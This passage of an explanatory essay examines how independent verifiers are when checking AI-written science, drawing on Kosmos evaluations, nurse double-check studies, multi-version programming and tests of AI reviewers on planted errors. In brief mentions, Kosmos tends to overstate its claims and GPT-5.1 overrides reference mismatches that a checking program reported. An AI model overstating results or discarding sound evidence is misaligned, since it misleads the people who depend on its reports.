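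It is unclear whether any of the evaluators were co-authors. The paper credits ten of its authors with "scientific evaluation of Kosmos output". One of them, Michaela Hinks, works at Edison and supervised the project, and another has a FutureHouse affiliation. But those ten may instead have taken part in a separate survey that asked academic groups how long the work would have taken them. If any of them judged the 102 statements, it is hard to call the evaluation independent, at least by auditors' standard of independence in appearance. The paper also doesn't state how many people judged each statement. It refers to "the evaluator", which suggests one, and the 79.4% figure doesn't account for that person's mistakes.

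The company had a clear interest in a good result. In its announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) offer the system at $200 a run and write that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate. But most of the 102 statements evaluated were individual results or points from the literature. Evaluators accepted only 57.9% of the syntheses, which are the statements that most resemble conclusions.

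However, Edison published the 57.9%, along with examples of refuted statements and a warning that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. A company determined to hide bad news would have left these out. Some errors may also count against Kosmos, because an evaluator working without the code might analyse the data in a different but defensible way and wrongly refute a correct statement. The 79.4% is useful as a careful company's test of its own product, which is closer to a Type C inspection than a Type A one.

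### An outside test in radiation biology

Later that month, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who have no stated tie to Edison, published their own test of Kosmos in *When AI Does Science*. They write in the introduction that systems like Kosmos had yet to undergo independent scientific evaluation, although they cite the Kosmos paper. They examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on how cells and tumours respond to radiation, and tested whether the genes it had picked for each did better than genes picked at random.

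The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. In four cell lines, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.40), and about 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative. The second was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly groups of genes respond in breast cancer cells. OGT was no better a predictor than many random genes, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.

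The third was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. The score based on these genes ranked patients somewhat better than chance (0.613 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing) and did better than about 98% of random gene sets. But more than a third of random gene sets were associated with at least as large a difference in risk.

Nusrat and Nusrat count one discovery as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. The record is worse if each claim is counted separately, because the supported hypothesis also contained the failed claim about OGT. However, "inconclusive" would be a better verdict than "false" for the first hypothesis. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation gives a p-value of about 0.08 on the standard test, so the data could hardly have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

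The CDO1 result may also be weaker than it looks. Kosmos had already searched the same dataset, and if it picked CDO1 for its high correlation there, the gene was bound to stand out when someone retested it on the same 16 cell lines. The researchers acknowledge that new datasets would have been better.

They do well on most of the five questions. Edison did not choose them, the paper mentions no money from the company, and nobody prevented them from publishing a hypothesis that failed. But they published the prompts they used to generate the hypotheses, which means they ran the system themselves. That makes them authors too, independent of the company but not of these outputs. They also decided which outputs to test. Someone auditing an AI system may phrase prompts or choose results in a way that exposes weaknesses, and a company may do so in a way that hides them.

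The two tests are compatible. A whole hypothesis is more like a synthesis statement than a single number. If 57.9% of Kosmos's hypotheses were sound, there would still be about a 38% chance that at most one of the three tested would hold up, so three hypotheses are far too few to show that Edison's figure is too high. The outside test is more valuable for its method. Its comparison with random genes showed that, for some findings, random genes did just as well, which an evaluator who only tried to reproduce the correlation would not notice.

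### Expertise against distance

However, outsiders may not know enough to check a claim. The people who collected a dataset often understand it best, and they may be the only ones with access to it. Several Kosmos discoveries came from data that the researchers had not yet published, so an outsider could not have checked them without help.

Insiders also know where things have gone wrong before. For a study of solar cells, the instructions to Kosmos included a warning that it had previously miscalculated the *fill factor*, a measure of a cell's quality. Kosmos was to use a summary table supplied by the researchers if its own result differed and it could not explain the discrepancy. An outsider with only the final report would not know that this number needed special attention. But whoever wrote that instruction also helped to determine the number, and was among the people least likely to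 notice if the table was wrong.

Expertise matters, as Huang and colleagues saw when annotators worked just outside their specialty. The THERP formulas for a second checker give a rough estimate of how much expertise is worth giving up for independence from the author.

Suppose 20 errors remain in a text after its author has checked it. An expert colleague ordinarily misses 40% of errors, but would miss more of these if they tend to overlook the same errors as the author. If this dependence is high, the colleague misses 70% of them and leaves 14. An outsider whose misses are unrelated to the author's would then be more useful as long as they missed less than 70%, even if they were considerably less skilled than the colleague. If dependence is moderate, the colleague misses 49%, and an outsider who misses 60% would do worse. Nobody has measured how dependent colleagues are when they check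 AI-written science. Dependence seems more likely to be high for a person who prompted the system and believes the result than for someone from another group in the same department.

An organisation can often have insiders supply the data, explain how they collected it and warn of known faults, while an outside specialist reaches the verdict. The specialist can use the data without accepting the author's reasoning. Edison, for example, gave its evaluators a dataset but withheld its own analysis of it. Insiders can still object if the specialist has misunderstood something, but they should do so after the first verdict is on record, so that a reader can see what changed and why.

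In a very small field, every competent person may be a collaborator, a rival or a former student of the author. A rival is independent of the author but may gain if the claim is wrong. If no one else is available, the organisation has to use someone with a known tie and disclose the tie. It can add a statistician or a specialist from a neighbouring field for the parts that don't need inside knowledge, such as looking up references and tracing numbers to their sources. The editor who questioned Topaz's reference did not need to know more about the subject than Topaz did.

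## Independence between verifiers

Two verifiers with no tie to the author can still miss the same errors, partly because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. They may also miss the same errors because the second has seen the first one's verdict, both rely on the same source, both have learned the same assumptions, or each expects the other to be careful.

### Seeing the first verdict

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. A check is independent if the two nurses examine the same work separately, without knowing each other's results. It is a *primed check* if they work together or one suggests what the other should find, according to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. A nurse who holds up a syringe and asks "five milligrams of morphine, right?" has primed her colleague.

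Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study of how nurses double-check medication in practice. Over 22 weeks in 2016, her team observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what each patient received and how any second check was done. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and prohibited nurses from sharing details of the drug before the check.

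| Second check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses did a second check more than 90% of the time, but almost never the kind the policy described. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a second check (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study found no significant reduction, but it could have missed a modest one. The comparison also depends on the 231 doses that did not get a full second check, which may have differed from the rest in ways the adjustment did not capture.

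Westbrook's article omits a contrary result. A second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if the checks caused the improvement, primed checks accounted for most of it. A nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure of a dose may get a more careful one than a nurse who needs a signature. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and that alone could reduce errors.

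The study had only 43 independent checks among its 5,140 doses, too few to show whether independent checks work better than primed ones. The data extraction trials provide a better comparison. Working separately had a clear advantage in the melatonin study but almost none in the larger trial.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows how a primed check can fail. The researchers saw 29 errors that a second check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

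### Reviews of double-checking

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of second checks on medication, only three of them of good quality. One of those three linked second checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

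The review concludes that there is too little evidence to say whether second checks reduce errors. PSQH objects that six of the 13 studies never tested the effect on errors. In the study with the positive result, researchers watched nurses give 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error with a second check were 0.44 times the odds without one. In an older randomised trial with 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That trial relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors.

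A newer study looks even more favourable. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found omitted doses in 11 of 260 prescriptions with a second check and in 27 of 192 without one. The rate was 70% lower with a second check, although the researchers misread the ratio of 0.30 as a 30% reduction. However, they identified checks and omissions from nurses' records, so a nurse too busy to fill in the chart could appear to have skipped both the check and the dose.

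People can skip most of a check even when it is mandatory. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne to prepare morphine for a mannequin. Their department requires an independent second check for opioids. The median pair carried out one of the seven parts of that check, although two assessors were in charge of the exercise. Between 37% and 45% of pairs missed each of the four planted errors, such as an expired bottle or a wristband with the wrong name.

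### Working from the same source

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. If the prescription is wrong, any number of people can compare it with the label and find that the two match.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested both kinds of error with 43 pairs of nurses, assigning some pairs to a task that required a second check and others to one that did not. All the pairs in the first group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% in the second. Only 33% of the first group and 9% of the second caught a wrong dose. Pfeiffer describes the dose error as a mistake in the prescription itself, so comparing the prescription with the syringe would not have revealed it. The two groups gave different drugs, and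 the difference in how often they caught the dose error was small enough to be due to chance.

Koyama and colleagues distinguish between errors that arise within one person and errors with an outside cause, such as illegible text. A second person helps with the first kind, because two nurses are unlikely to make the same slip. For the second kind, they suggest that a second person may help if that person hasn't been told what the text should say. That seems plausible for bad handwriting, which two people may read differently, but a second person doesn't help with a clearly printed mistake.

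Two verifiers who read only the 2011 study behind the ADHD claim would both miss the newer evidence that casts doubt on it, even if the organisation kept them apart. Two people who type the same words into the same database, or consult the same AI assistant, have a similar problem. Even documents that look different can share a source. In an earlier software experiment, programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but one person had written them all, so any misunderstanding of the task could have passed into every version.

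The hospital and software studies show how a shared source can defeat a check, but they did not compare the number of errors missed by verifiers who shared a source with the number missed by verifiers who used separate sources. It is therefore uncertain how much separate searches help.

### Sharing training and assumptions

The best-known test of whether people working separately make independent errors comes from programming. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They gave the students a single specification that earlier researchers had tested and told them not to discuss the project with each other, but let them use any reference books.

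Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a trusted program. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

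Some pairs from different universities failed together far more often than chance would predict.

| Virginia program (failures) | California program (failures) | Failed together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 12 (427) | 71 | 0.03 |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 20 (936) | 325 | 2.1 |

Every time program 8 failed, program 20 failed too, although their programmers worked at opposite ends of the country. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved both universities, so a local teaching habit can't explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

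One shared mistake concerned how to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. The mistake made one student's program fail 231 times and another's 37 times. Although neither student had copied anything, the first program failed whenever the second did.

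Working separately therefore did not make the students' errors independent. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students did name strikingly similar parts as the most difficult. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing removes unusual faults and leaves common ones. If something similar happens with AI-written text, the errors that remain after the author and a first verifier have checked it will tend to be ones that the next verifier also misses.

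The experiment can't separate the effect of shared training from that of the task's difficulty, because everyone solved the same problem. The programs were also short, and Knight and Leveson caution that other applications might give different results. Supporters of using several programs criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misdescribing it. Whether or not the exact tenfold excess holds for fact-checking, hiring verifiers from two universities and forbidding them to talk doesn't guarantee that their misses will be independent. Choosing people who use different methods is more likely to make their misses independent, as the railway experiment with code checkers and testers suggests.

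Some engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions and treating the output as correct when they agreed. An organisation that accepts a claim because two verifiers agree likewise assumes that both are unlikely to make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. But verifiers fail often enough that an organisation can check their independence by counting how often they fail together.

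### Relying on the other person

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In a simulation study published in March 2026, Westbrook's team looked for this effect among 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared drugs that contained planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members had to check separately. Across 640 opportunities to catch an error, nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%.

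If both nurses in a pair had worked as well as they did alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 88.6% of errors. Reduced effort may explain part of the shortfall. The first nurse in a pair was about 10% less likely to catch an error than when working alone. If the second nurse's performance had fallen just as much, and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 83.7%. That drop would account for a little less than half of the shortfall. The rest would have other causes, such as errors that were hard for everyone to catch. This estimate is rough because the comparison measured only the first nurse's decline.

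Pairs of nurses caught more errors than nurses working alone, even though each nurse in a pair may have tried less hard. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs", which is easy to misread as saying that pairs caught fewer errors.

The benefit depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years in the job caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with an independent second check. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a second check, a difference that could be due to chance. Their own checking also declined the most when a colleague checked after them. They caught 26% more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, perhaps because they expected the colleague to correct them. One simulation is weak evidence for that explanation, and none of the nurses was checking a scientific paper.

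People seem to check less carefully when nobody can tell who missed an error, so an organisation could record each verdict under the verifier's name and score it separately. It could also avoid telling verifiers whether someone else will check the same claim. The simulation tested neither measure.

### From the ward to the paper

The ward studies apply most directly to tasks such as looking up a reference or comparing a number with its source. Pfeiffer distinguishes checks like these, which need attention, from work that needs critical thinking, such as deciding whether a dose calculation is correct. Deciding whether a study supports a causal conclusion also needs critical thinking.

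Fact-checkers, like nurses, probably won't always carry out second checks as policy requires. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten second checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. A verifier with a deadline and a report that has looked fine so far faces several of the same pressures. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals require double checks only in higher-risk situations and provide the staff and tools to make them feasible.

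But independence should be much easier to arrange when checking a paper than when checking a drug. The Sydney policy required the second nurse to check in the first one's presence, and the check took an average of 6.4 minutes of a busy shift. A verifier can work alone, at a different place and time, and software can hide the first verdict until the second is recorded. The fact that primed checks didn't reduce errors in Sydney is therefore a poor guide to what a separate verifier would catch. The exact figure of 77.7% from the simulation doesn't carry over either, because nurses have the prescription and the drug in front of them, while verifiers often have to find the evidence.

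### A procedure for independent verdicts

A verdict is *independent* if the verifier reaches and records it without seeing the author's supporting case or another verifier's result. The following procedure combines the precautions that these studies suggest, but none of them tested the whole procedure.

1. Give both verifiers the same claim, the same surrounding text and the same written definitions of the verdicts. Otherwise they may disagree only because one is asking whether the cited paper supports the claim and the other is asking whether it is true. If a verifier has a question about the definitions, answer it in writing and send the answer to both. Knight and Leveson answered their programmers' questions by email, so that nobody got a hint in conversation, and told everyone when a question revealed a flaw in the specification.

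2. Withhold the first verdict, along with anything that gives it away, such as highlighted passages, search notes or comments in the margin. The selection of claims can give it away too. If the second verifier receives only claims that the first one flagged, they know the first verdict before they start, so the batch should also include claims that the first verifier passed.

3. Have each verifier search for evidence separately. Both must open the cited source, because the claim depends on it, but each should choose their own search terms and look for other work that might contradict it. They should keep a list of what they searched for and read. If possible, they should use different methods, with one recalculating a number that the other traces through the text.

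4. Have each verifier record a verdict, the passage or calculation behind it and how confident they are, before any contact with the other. The record should carry a date and stay unchanged even if the verifier later has second thoughts.

5. Compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. Two verifiers who pass a claim after reading the same paragraph provide less assurance than two who found separate evidence for it. If an important claim rests on a single shared source, someone should search again.

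6. Let the verifiers discuss their disagreements and show each other their evidence. If one changes their mind, add the new verdict and the reason for it to the record without deleting the old one.

7. Send what remains to an adjudicator, who should not see which verifier is more senior and should be free to reject both verdicts.

When a sentence has three checkable elements, both verifiers should give a verdict on each one. Otherwise they may flag the sentence for different reasons and appear to agree.

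### Before and after discussion

The running example shows why the order matters. On average, two independent verifiers both flag 7.2 of the example's 20 wrong claims, disagree on 9.6, and both miss 3.2. They also disagree on about 17 correct claims.

Suppose the two verifiers talk before recording anything and agree on one verdict whenever they differ. If the one who wants to pass the claim wins half the time, 4.8 of the disputed errors get through. Together with the 3.2 that both missed, that leaves 8 errors, as many as one verifier working alone would miss. The organisation has paid for a second verifier without reducing the number of errors, and the record shows unanimous verdicts.

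In practice, the person who is right should win more than half the time, since they may be able to point to a contradictory passage. If they won 80% of disputes, about 5 errors would remain and false alarms would fall from about 18 under the any-flag rule to about 4. Discussion is therefore a good way to clear up false alarms, but people don't always give way to the better evidence. Koyama and colleagues note that observers in a simulation saw junior nurses leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, some second nurses wrongly reassured a first nurse who had raised a concern. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, second annotators from neighbouring specialties deferred to the first.

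Discussion can be just as useful, with less risk, if the verifiers record their verdicts first. One can show the other a paper they hadn't found, or they may discover that they read an ambiguous term differently and that the claim needs rewording. If the verifier who is wrong persuades the other, the original flag is still on record and an adjudicator can return to it. Discussion will rarely catch the 3.2 errors that both missed, because neither verifier has a reason to bring them up.

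If verifiers discuss a claim before recording their verdicts, the organisation also loses the evidence of how independent they were. When they record separate verdicts on claims with known errors, it can count how often both miss the same error. Once they have agreed on their answers, nobody can tell whether both examined the claim or one just accepted the other's verdict.

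## Verifiers who use AI tools

A verifier can also get a second opinion on a claim from an AI tool. The tool can read dozens of papers in the time a person takes to read one, so it may find evidence the verifier would have missed. But it may also make the same mistake as the AI system that wrote the claim, and give a verifier who was about to flag the claim a persuasive reason to pass it.

### Specialists who saw an AI agent's evidence

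After the specialists had judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly on their own, Huang and colleagues had them review their verdicts in three further rounds. The specialists were shown the verdict and reasons of an AI agent that had searched the literature for evidence on each claim. When the agent's verdict differed from the one on record, the specialist compared the two sets of reasons and adopted the agent's verdict only if its evidence was stronger. The specialists knew that both they and the agent had made mistakes, but not how accurate the agent was.

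The last column gives the highest miss rate that fits each accuracy figure, calculated as for the unaided round by assuming no false alarms.

| Round | AI agent | Accuracy on hidden claims | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 47% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 23% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85–86% | 17% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 11% |

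The first assisted round brought the largest gain and took about a third as much expert time as the unaided one, because only 361 of the 621 claims needed any work and each took a little over half as long as before. Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to calculate how accurate the results would have been if the specialists had checked only some of the disagreements. Accuracy after three rounds would have reached 85.3% if they had checked a random half in each round, and 76.2% if they had checked a quarter.

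It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI evidence. The agents got stronger from round to round, but the specialists were also returning to claims they had already studied. People may find their own mistakes when told that a verdict is disputed, whatever the reasons given. The study had no group that reread disputed claims without seeing the agent's reasons, and none in which a second specialist took the agent's place.

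### Where the specialist and the agent went wrong

Huang and colleagues also report how often the specialist and the agent were each right, and what the specialist then decided. The specialists' accuracy in this breakdown rises from 60.8% to 80.4%, so the breakdown describes the first assisted round. The counts below are the published percentages applied to the 143 hidden claims.

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist afterwards | Claims |
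|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

The specialists were wrong on 39.2% of the claims at first and the agent on 27.3%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 10.7% (0.392 × 0.273). Both were wrong on 11.2%, a difference of less than one claim, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.02. In the railway experiment, the two pairs that used the same method had correlations of 0.26 and 0.29.

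However, these figures combine missed errors with false alarms, so the correlation between misses alone could be higher. The researchers also planted the errors themselves. An AI checker has no particular reason to share a mistake that a person introduced on purpose, but it may well share another language model's mistake if both learned it from the same text. The near-zero correlation is therefore good evidence that the agent and the specialists had different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the agent was independent of the AI systems that wrote the reports.

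Specialists gave up a correct verdict for the agent's wrong one on 2.8% of the claims. They could make this mistake only when they were right and the agent was wrong, and they made it in 4 of those 23 cases, or 17% (margin of error about 5% to 39%). When the agent was right and they were wrong, they kept their verdict in 8 of 40 cases. Altogether they settled 51 of 63 disputes correctly, or 81%, almost the same as the 80% assumed in the earlier example of two verifiers who discuss their differences.

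None of the 16 claims that both got wrong was put right, as one would expect when there is no dispute to settle.

Replacing the agent with a second specialist, also 60.8% accurate, would have raised accuracy to about 76% if the two specialists' errors were unrelated, and to about 71% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. These rough estimates assume that the first specialist would have settled 81% of the disputes correctly. The agent did better because it was more accurate than a specialist working alone and its errors barely overlapped with the specialists' errors.

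### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Earlier research gave more reason to worry about misleading advice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims with either a language model's explanations or a search engine. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving them arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people using the search engine. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that undergraduates judging mathematics answers still did no better when they could read the model's reasoning.

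The specialists who gave way to bad advice in 17% of cases had several advantages over those crowdworkers. They knew the subject, they had already written down their own verdict, and their full pay depended on hidden tests. They could also open the papers the agent cited and check the passages it quoted, whereas an explanation from a model's memory can only be judged by how plausible it sounds. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary verifier with a deadline would resist bad advice as well as the specialists did.

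Ignoring good evidence is a problem too, and AI models do it as well as people. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented or garbled references. One of the faults was a real title with another paper's authors. The researchers' own program, which compares each reference with online databases, caught 98.5% of these, while the language model GPT-5.1 caught 44.8%. When GPT-5.1 received the program's findings along with the reference, it still caught only 47.8%, because it tended to override the mismatches the program had reported. (The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so its own score is probably flattering.)

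### Two people with the same tool

An AI tool can make verifiers more accurate while making their errors more alike. The breakdown of the specialists' verdicts shows how this happens.

| | Specialists wrong before seeing the agent's verdict | Specialists wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent got right (104) | 38% | 8% |
| Claims the agent got wrong (39) | 41% | 51% |

Before they saw the agent's verdicts, the specialists did about equally well on both groups of claims. Afterwards, most of their remaining errors were on claims the agent had also got wrong.

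Now suppose that two such specialists both use this agent and have nothing else in common. Each is wrong on 19.6% of the claims, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8%. In fact both would be wrong on

0.727 × 0.077² + 0.273 × 0.513² = 7.6%

of the claims, twice as many. The shared tool alone gives their errors a correlation of about 0.24, even if they never meet.

The pair would still do better with the tool than without it, since two unaided specialists with independent errors would both be wrong on 15.4% of the claims. But an organisation that treated the two assisted verdicts as independent would get twice as many shared errors as it expected. It could reduce the overlap by giving the two people different tools, provided the tools make different mistakes.

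When verifiers choose their own tools, it is easy to overlook that they may share one. Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, a set of AI-written answers labelled by experts, and its verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. They then asked experts to recheck 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the label or the AI verdict. The experts reached the same verdict as DeepFact-Eval in 28 cases. However, they were allowed to use language models as well as search engines, and if they did, some of the agreement may only be between AI tools. The dataset also gives no reasons for its labels, so many of these disputes can't be settled conclusively.

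### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

If a person with an AI tool does so much better than a person alone, an organisation might want to drop the second verifier. Several groups have tested AI reviewers on their own with planted errors, much as the *BMJ* did with human reviewers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. His first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he replaced it with a harder one. Of eleven AI systems and settings, the best (GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning) caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

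The best system found 71% of the planted errors, far above the roughly 30% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, although the errors and fields were different. That system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, which is a lot to read, and Litvak did not measure how many were mistaken. An AI model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

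Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the errors and missed seven. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed far less than one error, and the best three alone would have missed about four. Some of this overlap is unsurprising because several of the systems were the same model with different settings. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a repeated run does not count as a second verifier.

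All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. No system flagged their absence. A fact-checker who works through a report sentence by sentence can similarly miss an important study that the report leaves out, because there is no sentence to flag.

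### Errors that AI reviewers share

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planting 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Its error categories are closer to those of a claim check, with separate results for wrong numbers, wrong mathematics and misreported citations. The test also included copies without planted errors, to measure how often the AI reviewers raised mistaken objections.

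On the astrophysics papers, the strongest systems caught 80% to 90% of the wrong numbers but were much worse at catching misreported citations. On average, the ten better systems caught 9% of the subtle citation errors, such as slightly misquoted values, and only 24% of the blatant ones, such as reversals of the cited paper's conclusion.

Opening the cited paper made a large difference. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, looks up and reads the cited papers for every statement it selects for checking, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors. No other system caught more than 26.7%, including Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent that could have downloaded the papers but never did. Most of the citation errors Skepthical missed were in statements it had not selected for checking. Human verifiers also miss errors this way.

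On the machine-learning papers, several systems did as well as Skepthical without opening the sources. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this partly to the planted errors, more of which could be spotted from general knowledge of the field, and partly to the models being more familiar with the machine-learning literature. A tool that checks claims without opening the sources may therefore seem reliable to computer scientists but fail in a smaller field.

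For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the objections on clean copies were clearly false. This is a share of objections, so it can't be compared with a false alarm rate. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Most of these judgments also came from other AI models or automatic checks. The researchers compared the detection results with a human's on only one paper.

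The systems' errors overlapped to very different degrees. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between pairs of reviewers on the astrophysics papers ranging from about 0.2 to 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code, given similar instructions, had a correlation of 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 on numbers and on citations. The table shows what these correlations and the published detection rates imply for the 45 errors of each kind.

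| | Missed by Skepthical | Missed by Claude Code | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Citation errors | 24 | 33 | 18 |

The two systems work very well together for checking numbers. For citations, they are almost as independent, but 40% of the errors still get past both because each system misses so many on its own. An organisation that chose tools only for their low correlation would not notice this.

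The correlation can also be much higher, as in the panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who cite the same estimate as Xin, add that using a model from another developer reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

### Can an AI tool replace the second person?

A program can probably handle some checks, such as recalculating a percentage or looking up a reference, because it doesn't get tired and an organisation can run it on every claim. The case for relying on AI is weaker when a check requires judgment, partly because the tools differ so much. Huang and colleagues compared their own tool, DeepFact-Eval, with several others on claims in reports from deep research systems. One of these, GPT-Researcher, judged 69% of the claims correctly, but it accepted nearly everything, and its published scores imply that it caught only about a quarter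 of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 caught about three-quarters, although specialists had by then revised some of the labels after reading its evidence, which may have favoured it.

Tools that flag more can create too much work for the person checking the flags. In the test of reference checkers by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the valid ones. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, it would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 158. Letting GPT-5.1 search three databases raised its detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it then wrongly flagged almost half of the valid references, because it tended to treat a paper missing from one database as invented. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of valid references to papers published after its training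 data ended, compared with 41% of valid references in the main test.

An AI tool may also confirm a mistake that someone has already made. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger audited their own dataset, they found 27 real references that had been labelled as faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also flagged 19 of them as faulty, and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. At their usual false alarm rates, each would have flagged about 4. Using Sonnet to double-check the original labels would have confirmed 70% of these mistakes.

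AI reviewers can still find serious errors in AI-written work. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents work on optimisation theory, and the agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later found that the certifying program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the original results survived. The agents corrected this before any person had looked at the work. But nobody has independently reviewed the same material, so it is unknown how many errors both the writing and reviewing agents missed.

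In the closest comparison between AI and human extraction, a 2025 test by Gartlehner and colleagues, one person checking Claude's data extraction was about as accurate as an all-human process. The test doesn't show that an AI tool could check a person's extraction, or that a second AI tool could replace the human checker.

An organisation with only one verifier for a claim should therefore give that person an AI tool, since the likely gain is large. If it can afford two people for its most important claims, it should keep both and add the tool. The second person is most valuable on claims that the first verifier and the tool both passed, because there is no disagreement to reveal a mistake. A person is also somewhat independent of the AI author, which another language model may not be.

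### Own verdict first, AI evidence second

The order in which a verifier works affects how independent the first verdict is. Someone who reads the AI tool's verdict before forming their own is doing a primed check. Huang and colleagues always asked for the specialist's own verdict first and did not test the reverse order, so the size of the loss is unknown. But only a verdict recorded beforehand can show whether the tool changed it. The following order keeps most of the independence and still makes use of the tool:

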